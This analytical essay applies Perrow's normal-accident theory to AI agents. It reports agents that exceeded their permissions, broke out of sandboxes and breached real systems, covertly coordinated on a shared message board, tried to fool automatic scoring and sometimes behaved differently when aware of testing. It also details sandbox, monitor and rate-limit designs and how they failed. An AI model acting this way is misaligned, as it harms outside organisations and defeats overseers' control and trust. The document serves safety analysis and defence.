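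Design choices therefore account for all the tight coupling in this example and about half of the complexity. The rest of the complexity comes from the model itself or from running it in a loop. An essay on AIhub similarly points out that when an agent deletes a company's live service, people defined its permissions, designed its training and authorized its deployment. This is more convincing about permissions than about training, because developers who design a training process can't choose exactly what the model learns from it.

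An agent is also easier to stop than a reactor, whose fuel goes on producing heat for days after it is shut down. Programs the agent has started or data it has sent elsewhere may outlast it, but no physical process has to continue, as Perrow saw was the case in nuclear power.

Perrow's list is misleading in counting alternative methods as a sign of loose coupling. He included them because they help people recover from a failure, but an agent can also use them to get around a restriction. Developers train agents to persist through difficult tasks and let them choose their methods, a freedom that Singh (2026) calls "delegated discretion" in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*. The more methods an agent can find, the less any single barrier separates it from the rest of the system.

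Some engineers want to give AI agents more control of live systems. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) discusses Boris Tane's proposal that agents respond first when software fails and call a person only for problems they cannot solve. Hochstein considers AI agents the most complex software people have ever built. Under the proposal, recovery would depend on the part of the system that its operators understand least.

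### Many agents

Using several agents can add slack if one can take over from another or catch its mistakes. But copies of the same model share its weaknesses, so a single flaw can affect the worker, the checker and the replacement. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) also warns that similar agents can trust one another even when some of them cause harm, which lets bad behavior spread quickly.

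In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that held back from an action because it judged it unauthorized. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent went ahead. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Copies of the same model therefore do not always fail together.

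OpenAI intended each of these agents to work alone on its own task, which would have made the tests about as loosely coupled as a system can be. But the agents found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service, and they began to pool their discoveries and divide up the work. This moved the tests toward the dangerous quadrant, although nobody at OpenAI had decided to connect them. The agents also used access that nobody had given them, so it is no longer true that, as *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) stated, the harm AI does is limited to the power people put directly in its control.

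### The developer

The developer's system includes its staff, training runs, tests and release decisions. Perrow put research and development firms near universities on his chart, as complex but loosely coupled. An AI company fits there in some ways, because it can delay a training run or a release. OpenAI, for example, paused some of its training after the July incident.

Other links are tighter. Training is a common-mode connection, because a fault in it reaches every copy of the model and everything the company builds on that model. OpenAI later found that training had reinforced complex forms of cheating, which became more frequent during a run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for the incident. Unauthorized communication between agents had also increased, and both behaviors then appeared in the tests. The agents in training and those under test also used the same internal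 service, so a problem in one activity could spread to the other.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) that competition removes the remaining slack, because people who want to delay a release have to prove that it is unsafe. They also say that safety teams, product teams and managers work with different information, so a warning may never reach the person who could act on it. Perrow described the same drawback of loose coupling at Three Mile Island. An AI developer can therefore be coupled tightly enough for faults to spread but too loosely for warnings to get through.

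### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Its models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. According to OpenAI, 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another were among these 198.

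Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's account. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the June 27 alert, and Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face.

| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent in training leaves the first message for others on the shared service |
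| Late May | An internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
| July 8 | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents set up a new message board |
| July 11–13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face reaches its peak |
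| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI system it cannot identify |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected its data |
| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its responsibility |

The research organizations METR and Redwood Research investigated separately at OpenAI's request. By Forlini's account, they identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They obtained some private data from Hugging Face and later gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI. OpenAI says its customers' data were not affected.

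METR and Redwood found that the agents were trying to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could fool it. The agents were not looking for the answers to the test, which they could already produce without solving the tasks as intended. The scoring program OpenAI used did not make the check they were trying to get past, so the attack did not improve their scores.

OpenAI had monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down as it works, but it was not running them on these tests. The company had reserved its closest monitoring for the "highest risk workloads", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told Forlini that watching agents' logs is "101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI later concluded that the current version of its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before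 the agents breached Hugging Face.

### System accident or avoidable failure?

The incident has much in common with a system accident. Reduced safeguards, a shared service, very hard tasks, long running times and a mistaken belief about scoring were each manageable alone, and nobody at OpenAI expected them to combine as they did. The people in charge also misread their situation. When they rebuilt the shared service after July 5, they wiped the message board without understanding what it meant. On July 17 they contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim of an attack that had come from their own company.

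Perrow did not call Chernobyl, Bhopal or Fukushima normal accidents, because people had made avoidable mistakes or ignored warnings. Other writers use the label more freely. Bianchi and colleagues, for instance, say Chernobyl happened very much as Perrow had outlined. Kroll and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the hazards behind such disasters, including Three Mile Island, were well known beforehand.

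OpenAI had at least three warnings before the attack. It says that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals should have led to an earlier response. Perrow made a similar defence of the operators at Three Mile Island, but it is weaker here because OpenAI's warnings came from inside the company and concerned the same behavior on the same service. On June 27, responders traced the alert to agents that were using the message board to move through the network, but they let the evaluation continue.

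The organization also had time to stop the agents, even though they worked very fast. The first failures at Three Mile Island came within seconds of one another, whereas two months passed between the first message and the attack on Hugging Face, and about three days between the new message board and the first breach. The organization did not use this slack because the people who noticed the early signs were not the people who handled the outage, and no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning.

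By Perrow's standard, the attack in July was an avoidable management failure. The first message board looks more like the start of a system accident, since it arose from an interaction that nobody had planned and OpenAI had little reason to expect. If staff had stopped the tests in late May or June, the result would probably have been a minor incident inside one company.

The distinction affects who takes the blame. The US Senate, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general have opened inquiries. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators may give the company a defense if they concentrate on the model's behavior and neglect the design of its environment and management's decisions. Singh likewise argues that talk of agents "going rogue" hides OpenAI's responsibility for the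 conditions that allowed the breach. Calling the breach a normal accident could also hide that responsibility, by suggesting that nobody could have prevented it.

Barkett and colleagues offer an explanation between these two. They think organizations come to accept a dangerous practice because it has not yet caused a disaster, and they apply this explanation to Three Mile Island alongside Perrow's. The decision to continue on June 27 and the restart in July both fit this pattern. But two months is a short time for such a habit to form. Their three historical cases also all ended in disaster, so the cases show how the process works but not how often it leads to disaster.

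Neither explanation accounts for what the agents contributed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security, meaning that the models' behavior was at fault as well as the barriers around them. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that AI safety researchers have largely seen a crisis of alignment, and they look for a middle ground between that view and the cybersecurity community's. Both descriptions matter for Perrow's analysis because the agents made the unplanned connection and the shared service allowed it. Better managers could have prevented the attack in July, but preventing the first message in May would have required either agents less inclined to contact one another or an environment where they couldn't leave messages.

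## Sandboxes and limited permissions

Developers usually separate agents from one another, and from anything else they do not need, by running them in sandboxes. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep programs inside it from reaching other systems. It may be a container, which separates a program from the rest of its machine, or a virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer in software. The agent can write files, run programs and make mistakes in the sandbox, and the developer can delete the sandbox afterwards.

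A sandbox is weaker than an air gap, in which a computer has no outside network connection. An agent can work behind an air gap only if its model runs there too. Otherwise the sandbox needs at least one connection, to the computers that run the model. Many sandboxes restrict their connections with an allowlist, which names the outside addresses a program may contact. Least privilege is the rule that a program or agent gets only the permissions its task needs, and it applies both inside and outside a sandbox. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists it as the first of ten principles for managing the risks of agents.

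A sandbox containing only a copy of the program files prevents the coding agent from the earlier example from reaching live data or web pages. This reduces complexity in Perrow's sense, because fewer parts can interact by accident. It also loosens coupling, because a mistake cannot affect the live service until somebody transfers the agent's work.

Least privilege limits what an agent can do through its remaining connections. For example, an agent that has to consult a customer database can be given permission to read but not to write. It can still see a customer's order, and might pass the details to somebody who should not have them, but it cannot delete the order. Neither sandboxing nor least privilege makes the model easier to understand, so the complexity that comes from the model itself remains.

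Both measures also limit how much harm one run can do. *How we contain Claude across products*, by Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the risk of an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could cause, which engineers call the blast radius. Anthropic writes that training and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but that the blast radius grows as companies give agents more access. The company now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of its own internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The blast radius is close to what Perrow called catastrophic potential, although he applied his term to whole technologies rather than to a single agent.

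### A layered arrangement

No single barrier is reliable enough for a capable agent, so developers combine several. Suppose a company tests thousands of times whether an agent can break into a set of simulated computers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes most of the layers that such a test needs.

Anthropic blocks all outbound traffic from the sandbox by default. Programs inside can contact an outside address only if somebody has approved it, so a connection stays blocked if staff forget to configure it. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic recommends approving only the connection to the model.

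The company also keeps credentials outside the sandbox. The agent needs a key to call the model, but software outside the sandbox can hold the key and add it to each request. Kletz's principle for chemical plants applies here, since an agent cannot leak a password that the sandbox does not contain. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from an authorized user, so little marked them as suspicious. Anthropic concluded that only the environment could have prevented the theft, by blocking the traffic and keeping the credentials out of reach.

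If an agent does reach another machine on the company's network, identity checks between services can still stop it, because each service verifies what is contacting it before responding. Oil reached the engine room of Perrow's tanker simply because the two were close together, and identity checks prevent a similar problem, in which programs can interact just because they are on the same network. The checks do not help if the agent holds valid credentials, which is another reason to keep credentials outside the sandbox.

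Before each run, staff verify that the sandbox is closed. Anthropic asks its testing partners to have the model look for weaknesses, first by examining the configuration and then by trying to get out. People supervise this test closely and run it without an internet connection, ideally inside a second sandbox. Partners should also confirm that the task can be solved, because agents that cannot complete a task often look for other ways to do it. OpenAI's agents mostly discussed tasks that its models had never solved, which fits this advice.

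During the run, a monitor reads the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic and compares them with the permitted scope. If the agent goes beyond that scope, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic's version blocks the action before the agent's software carries it out. A monitor that only logs events would help investigators but not stop a failure from spreading.

These layers protect better than a single layer only if they can fail separately. If the same person configures the network, writes the agent's instructions and sets the monitor's rules, one misunderstanding can make all three fail (a common-mode failure).

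Anthropic's experience with its products suggests that such arrangements tend to break in their custom-built parts. The standard isolation software held, but parts that Anthropic had built around it failed. One of these was the allowlist for Claude Cowork, a desktop agent for office work. The list included Anthropic's own service, because the product cannot work without it, and an outside party reported that files could be sent through that approved address to somebody else's account. Anthropic now thinks of an allowlist as a "capability grant", since approving an address also approves everything a program can do there. It fixed the problem by keeping the connection but allowing only requests that carry a token issued for that session.

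Isolation also makes a system harder to monitor. Customers' security software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Cowork ran, so Anthropic gave administrators logs that they could retrieve afterwards. Perrow counted indirect information as a source of complexity, so a sandbox can reduce the number of interactions while making the remaining ones harder to observe. In an early version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and any fault at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic loosened this coupling by moving the agent's main program out of the virtual machine and leaving in it only the code that the agent executes.

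### Anthropic's July incidents

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its cybersecurity tests for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The six runs involved three models and affected three organizations. In the most serious incident, which involved four runs of one test, Claude obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, the model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

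All the tests took place in environments from Irregular, an outside testing company. Claude had to find a piece of data hidden on a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude that the network was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the internet connection open. The models therefore didn't have to break through a barrier to reach the internet, unlike OpenAI's agents, which got out of a sealed sandbox. An editor's note in Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* corrects an earlier version on this point.

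In its August account, Anthropic wrote that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. When the configuration was wrong, nothing else stopped the agents. Nobody had checked every path to the internet before the tests, and no monitor followed the runs in real time. The models also ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds before release, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

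The instructions might have provided another layer of protection, but they were based on the same mistaken belief as the configuration. They also made matters worse because Claude, having been told that it was offline, assumed the real systems it found were part of the exercise. One model recognized that its target was real and continued anyway. Another noticed signs of the real internet but convinced itself that it was still in a simulation. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it realized that the target was real. Anthropic now advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, instead of as claims about the environment that may be false.

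Several small failures combined in these incidents, as they do in a system accident. In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. But checking the connection would have prevented every incident, so by Perrow's standard they were avoidable. They support the case for verification more than the view that nobody can contain agents.

The incidents also went unnoticed for a long time. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the intrusions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth incident, from January, which the July search had missed and staff found only in August. It also happened in a test built by Irregular, so the supplier was a common-mode connection for all four. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs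 of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The search was reassuringly thorough, but it came seven months after the first incident.

Anthropic had strengthened its containment before July. Starting in April, it set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default, required internal services to verify one another's identity, and retired some shared services. Anthropic said this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". After the incidents, it paused cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, added a monitor that can end a run, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes. It also asked every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to adopt the same precautions.

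When Anthropic reviewed recent tests inside its own sandboxes, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had exploited several misconfigurations, but without compromising outside systems. The review is a self-assessment and covers a short period. If it is right, badly configured sandboxes are currently a more common problem than broken ones, and careful staff can correct much of it. Breakouts may become relatively more common as models become more capable.

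### Test rates

Developers also test what an agent does when its sandbox has a hole in it. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes an Anthropic test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, each with something outside it that would help the agent finish. Recent Claude models sometimes reached outside, but went on to behave in misaligned ways far less often than earlier models did. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) gives the newer models' rates as 21 to 32 percent for reaching outside and 0.6 to 1.6 percent for misusing what they found, across 26 environments.

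The result therefore depends heavily on what the testers count. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports on tests in a weakened sandbox that counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside it:

| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the model's safety report, gives a rate of 1.5 percent, less than half the figure in this comparison. Small differences between such rates mean little unless we know which scenarios were tested. But the fall from 39 percent is large enough to suggest a real improvement, especially as Mythos 5 was one of the models in the July incidents.

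The tests guarantee that the sandbox has an opening and that something useful lies beyond it, so these figures measure how often agents use such an opening. The rate at which agents leave their sandboxes in ordinary use is roughly that figure multiplied by the probability that both conditions hold. If one sandbox in a thousand met both conditions, an agent that used such openings 30 percent of the time would do so in 3 of every 10,000 runs. Better sandboxes make openings rarer, and better training makes agents less likely to use them.

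A test might also understate the risk, because a model that suspects it is being tested may behave better. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a separate set of audits in which reviewers examined the models' internal states. They concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic did not estimate how much this changed the models' behavior, or in which direction, so nobody can correct the sandbox rates for it. However, routine tasks may be less likely than a difficult security challenge to lead an agent to misbehave. Anthropic says that cybersecurity tests are unusually likely to produce such behavior because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles.

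Even a very small incident rate matters when companies run agents many times. If each run has a probability *p* of causing an incident, the expected number of incidents in *n* runs is *np*. If the runs are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed were affected, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 100,000 runs would have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one incident, and a million runs would produce about 43. Growth in use can also cancel an improvement. The drop from 39 to 3.1 percent is nearly thirteenfold, so thirteen times as many runs under the same conditions would bring the total back to where it was.

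However, runs are not fully independent. Four of the six affected runs came from a single misconfigured test, and copies of a model share the same dispositions. Failures are therefore likely to come in clusters with long gaps between them, and a company could mistake a gap for proof that its sandboxes work.

Simple measures also lower these rates. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, checking its actions before they ran, and giving it a way to report weaknesses in the sandbox. These measures reduced how often models reached outside it by up to 96 percent. A cut of that size would take a rate of one in three down to about one in 75. That is a great improvement, but the rate is still too high for an agent to be safe without a reliable barrier around it.

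### When the task needs the open internet

A sandbox without internet access suits most security tests, because testers can simulate the targets, but it does not suit agents that need to find information or complete tasks online. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. This 21 percent rate comes from a small sample in which the model was asked to break into computers and had no cyber safeguards. Verifying the sandbox would not have prevented the incident, because the testers had chosen to allow internet access.

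The institute no longer gives models internet access by default. For tests that need it, Anthropic said in August that it would work with outside testers to determine whether they could reliably detect and halt a run that left its scope. In October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work, in most cases by working around a restriction. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The tests lose some realism, but most can continue.

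A customer's agent may have no such alternative. Suppose its task is to compare hotels, book one and write to the owner about a late arrival. An allowlist would protect the customer from unknown sites, but nobody can list every useful site in advance, and approving a site lets the agent use all its functions. Read-only access would let the agent compare hotels but not book one. The customer can still give the agent a payment card with a low limit, keep private files out of its reach, and issue a token that expires when the task ends. These limits cap the loss from any one run, but the agent can still book the wrong hotel or send the owner false information.

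What a sandbox can contain therefore depends on what the agent has to reach:

| Task | What the agent must reach | What a sandbox can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Security test on simulated computers | The model | The whole task |
| Running code to analyze a file | A copy of the file | The whole task |
| Changing a company's software | A copy of the code | The work, until somebody puts it into service |
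| Research on the web | Many sites, mainly to read | Damage to the customer's other files and accounts |
| Booking, buying or writing to people | Other people's systems | The same, but not the action itself |

For the first two tasks, isolation loosens coupling without making the result much worse. Software work falls in between, because the sandbox provides slack only if somebody examines the changes before they go live. A booking agent with no outside connections can't book anything, so isolating it completely amounts to abandoning it.

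## Rate limits, delays and automatic halts

When an agent has to act on other people's systems, its owner can still slow it down. A rate limit caps the number of actions an agent can take in a given period. A delay holds an action before it takes effect. Some email programs, for example, delay sending so that people can take back a message. An automatic halt stops the agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to decide. All three loosen coupling by giving people more time to respond, but they leave interactive complexity largely unchanged.

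### The arithmetic of limits

Engineers often set rate limits with a rule called the token bucket. The bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and *r* new tokens arrive every hour until it is full. Each action uses one token, and the agent has to wait when the bucket is empty. The agent starts with at most *b* tokens and gains at most *rt* more in *t* hours, so it can take at most *b* + *rt* actions in that time. A larger *b* allows longer bursts, while *r* limits the average rate in the long run.

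A simple formula gives the harm from a fault that repeats:

harm = actions per hour × hours to detect and stop × harm per action

If a faulty agent makes 3,600 wrong changes an hour and staff need two hours to notice and stop it, it will make 7,200 wrong changes. A limit of 60 changes an hour reduces this to 120, or to 140 if the limit also allows a burst of 20. The table excludes bursts.

| Arrangement | Time to detect and stop | Wrong changes |
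|---|---|---|
| One agent, no limit | Two hours | 7,200 |
| One agent, limit of 60 an hour | Two hours | 120 |
| One agent, no limit, automatic halt | One minute | 60 |
| 1,000 agents, limit of 60 an hour each | Two hours | 120,000 |
| 1,000 agents sharing a limit of 60 an hour | Two hours | 120 |

A fast automatic halt does better here than the rate limit, and it doesn't slow the agent's normal work. But it works only if somebody has told the software what to look for. A rate limit also restrains faults that nobody thought of, so it protects better against system accidents. It slows useful work as much as mistakes, but owners can avoid much of this slowdown by limiting only the actions that change something and letting the agent read without a limit.

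Rate limits on individual agents do little to restrict total activity when a company runs a thousand of them. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face took tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Even 90,000 actions would average fewer than three an hour for each agent, so a limit of 60 an hour on each might hardly have slowed them. A limit has to apply to the combined actions of all the agents, including any new ones they start.

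Rate limits also don't prevent a single irreversible act, such as an agent deleting the only copy of a database. A delay is more useful here, and many storage services already keep deleted files for some days before erasing them. If an act takes effect immediately and nobody can undo it, as when an agent publishes private data, the owner can require a person's approval first.

Rate limits do not prevent harm that builds slowly. An agent that adds one subtle flaw a day to a company's software stays below any practical limit, so the only remedy is to find the problem sooner. If nobody notices for a year, the software will contain 365 flaws.

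### The flash crash

Financial markets are the best-documented precedent, because trading software has long acted faster than people can follow. On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index was briefly down nearly 1,000 points, about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within minutes.

A fund manager had started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, known as E-minis. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. This resembled a rate limit but had no fixed ceiling. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster. *The Flash Crash*, a paper on high-frequency trading, reports that by 2:45 p.m. orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning.

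At that point an automatic safeguard paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to recover, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The pause was apparently long enough for trading programs to reset and new orders to arrive, though five seconds is too short for most people to reconsider a decision. The slack a pause provides therefore depends on how fast the process runs and on who or what can use the time.

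The pause didn't protect the rest of the market. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, said in testimony that share prices kept falling after the futures had stopped because the stock market had no such safeguard. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account, and some shares later traded for as little as a penny. Among the stock exchanges, only the New York Stock Exchange had a mechanism that slowed trading. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators at first suspected this mismatch had made the disruption worse.

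The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, responded in June 2010 with a rule for halting trading. If a stock moved 10 percent within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it simultaneously for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). From 2013, price bands replaced this rule. Exchanges now block trades too far above or below a stock's recent average price, and pause trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

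### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a 45-minute fault. The firm had meant to install new trading software on eight servers, but a technician missed one, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the old code had counted the shares it bought or sold so that it could stop when an order was complete. Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never tested the old code again. The new software reused the signal that had once activated the old code, so the eighth server began sending orders without stopping and produced 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

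That is about 1,500 trades a second, at an average loss of $115 each. If the loss had built up evenly, an automatic halt after one minute would have kept it to about $10 million. This estimate is rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight could sell its unwanted shares.

The Knight account that received the unwanted shares had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders. At the average pace of the unwanted trading, the account would have exceeded the limit in about a second. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen, gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits. It also lagged when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build an automatic shutdown, because it already had one for some strategies of one trading group.

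Knight's other controls missed the problem because they checked orders before the faulty software processed them, when there were only 212 orders and nothing was wrong with them. The SEC faulted the firm for having no adequate check immediately before orders went to the market, and no limit on its total exposure that would stop trading automatically.

At Knight, as at Three Mile Island, several small failures combined in a way nobody had expected. But the SEC concluded that having a second person check the installation could have prevented the event, and Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened. The event was therefore avoidable by Perrow's standard. An automatic halt would still have limited the loss, even though the staff had overlooked the cause.

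### Do halts calm trading?

The United States also has halts for the whole stock market. Trading stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent in a day, and again at 13 percent. A 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The 7 percent halt took effect four times in March 2020. Exchanges and trading firms reviewed these market-wide circuit breakers in the MWCB Working Group, which concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Its members were partly judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how prices would have moved without the halts.

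China's experience was much worse. From January 2016, a 5 percent fall in its main index stopped trading for fifteen minutes, and a 7 percent fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on January 4, the first day of trading under the rule, and again on January 7. On both days it fell from the first threshold to the second within minutes of the market reopening, and on January 7 trading lasted less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule that night. The thresholds were so close together that traders who saw the first halt had good reason to sell before the second.

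Economists use the term "magnet effect" for the way a trading halt's threshold seems to draw prices towards it. In a 1994 theoretical paper, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam showed that traders who fear a halt may trade earlier, which can make price swings larger. Hui Chen and colleagues used a different model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) and found that a circuit breaker makes prices more likely to reach its threshold.

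The data are less clear. In a 2003 study of Taiwan's daily price limits, Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices accelerated towards the upper limit, but they found only weak evidence of the same effect near the lower limit, which matters more in a crash. Lee, Ready and Seguin reported in 1994 that individual New York stocks were 50 to 115 percent more volatile on the day after a halt than after comparable periods without one. However, exchanges halt a stock when something unusual is happening, so comparable periods are hard to find. On balance, halts seem to help when they are rare and unexpected, as in 2010, and can do harm when traders anticipate them.

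This has limited bearing on AI. A program with a simple fault has no information about its limit, so it cannot rush to act before the limit takes effect. But a capable agent might rush if it can see how many actions it has left, or it might look for a way around the limit. This is a reason to keep limits where an agent cannot change them and to test how it behaves near them.

### Limits and halts for AI agents

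AI providers already limit how many requests each customer can send per minute and how much text the model will process. They do this mainly to share out computing power and prevent abuse, and they usually give higher limits to customers who spend more. These limits are a poor safeguard against a faulty agent because they measure use of the model, not the actions that follow. A single reply can contain a program that makes thousands of changes, much as 212 orders became 4 million trades at Knight. A safety limit should therefore apply at the last step before an action reaches the outside world.

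In the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents, Bengio and colleagues make interruptibility one of their ten principles. People must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent must not be able to tamper with the controls. Developers should therefore build those controls outside the agent's reasoning, since the model may not follow a written instruction to stop when told.

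Bengio and colleagues also recommend intermediate steps between letting an agent run and shutting it down. IBM has proposed a "containment ladder" that first limits how often an agent can use its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with a kill switch. The lower steps matter because staff who can only shut an agent down completely may wait too long to do so. Anthropic's service for running agents sets a hard limit on how many can work at once in a session, which partly addresses the problem of fleets of agents.

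Runtime assurance, another of the ten principles, is relevant to slow harm. An agent that works for weeks builds up memory and may no longer behave as it did when its owner tested it. Bengio and colleagues want software independent of the agent to monitor it for such drift, and they want copies of the agent's memory saved so that the owner can restore an earlier state. They acknowledge that the evidence behind their principles varies, and that methods for systems of many agents are still being researched.

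A halt also has to take effect without a long debate. In the formula, the time to detect and stop includes the decision by OpenAI's on-call staff to let the evaluation continue after the June 27 alert. An automatic halt would have stopped the agents, and somebody would have had to justify restarting them. The drawback is false alarms, and if these are frequent, staff will be tempted to raise the threshold or turn the halt off.

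### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would make some of these controls compulsory. The Department of Homeland Security would require large AI companies to maintain the ability to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The department would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the model's output, reducing its computing power or disabling one capability.

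The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop and are available to outside customers, if the company earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. These include interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, loss of control, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million of damage. After such an incident, the department could order a company to slow or stop its system. An appeal would not suspend the order, and a company that defied it could be fined up to $20 million a day.

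These powers would do more to shorten the time it takes to stop a system than the time it takes to notice a problem. A government order would usually come too late to interrupt agents that cause their damage over a weekend. The duty to maintain working controls is more useful because it applies before anything goes wrong.

Lieu's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, which he described in *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026). The bill would probably not have covered it. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that companies do not offer to others. The testing exclusion is understandable, since testers need to provoke bad behavior to study it, but it could be limited to incidents that stay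 inside the test environment.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on July 23, and in late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January. Otherwise its sponsors will have to reintroduce it, although by then Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in a House his party controls.

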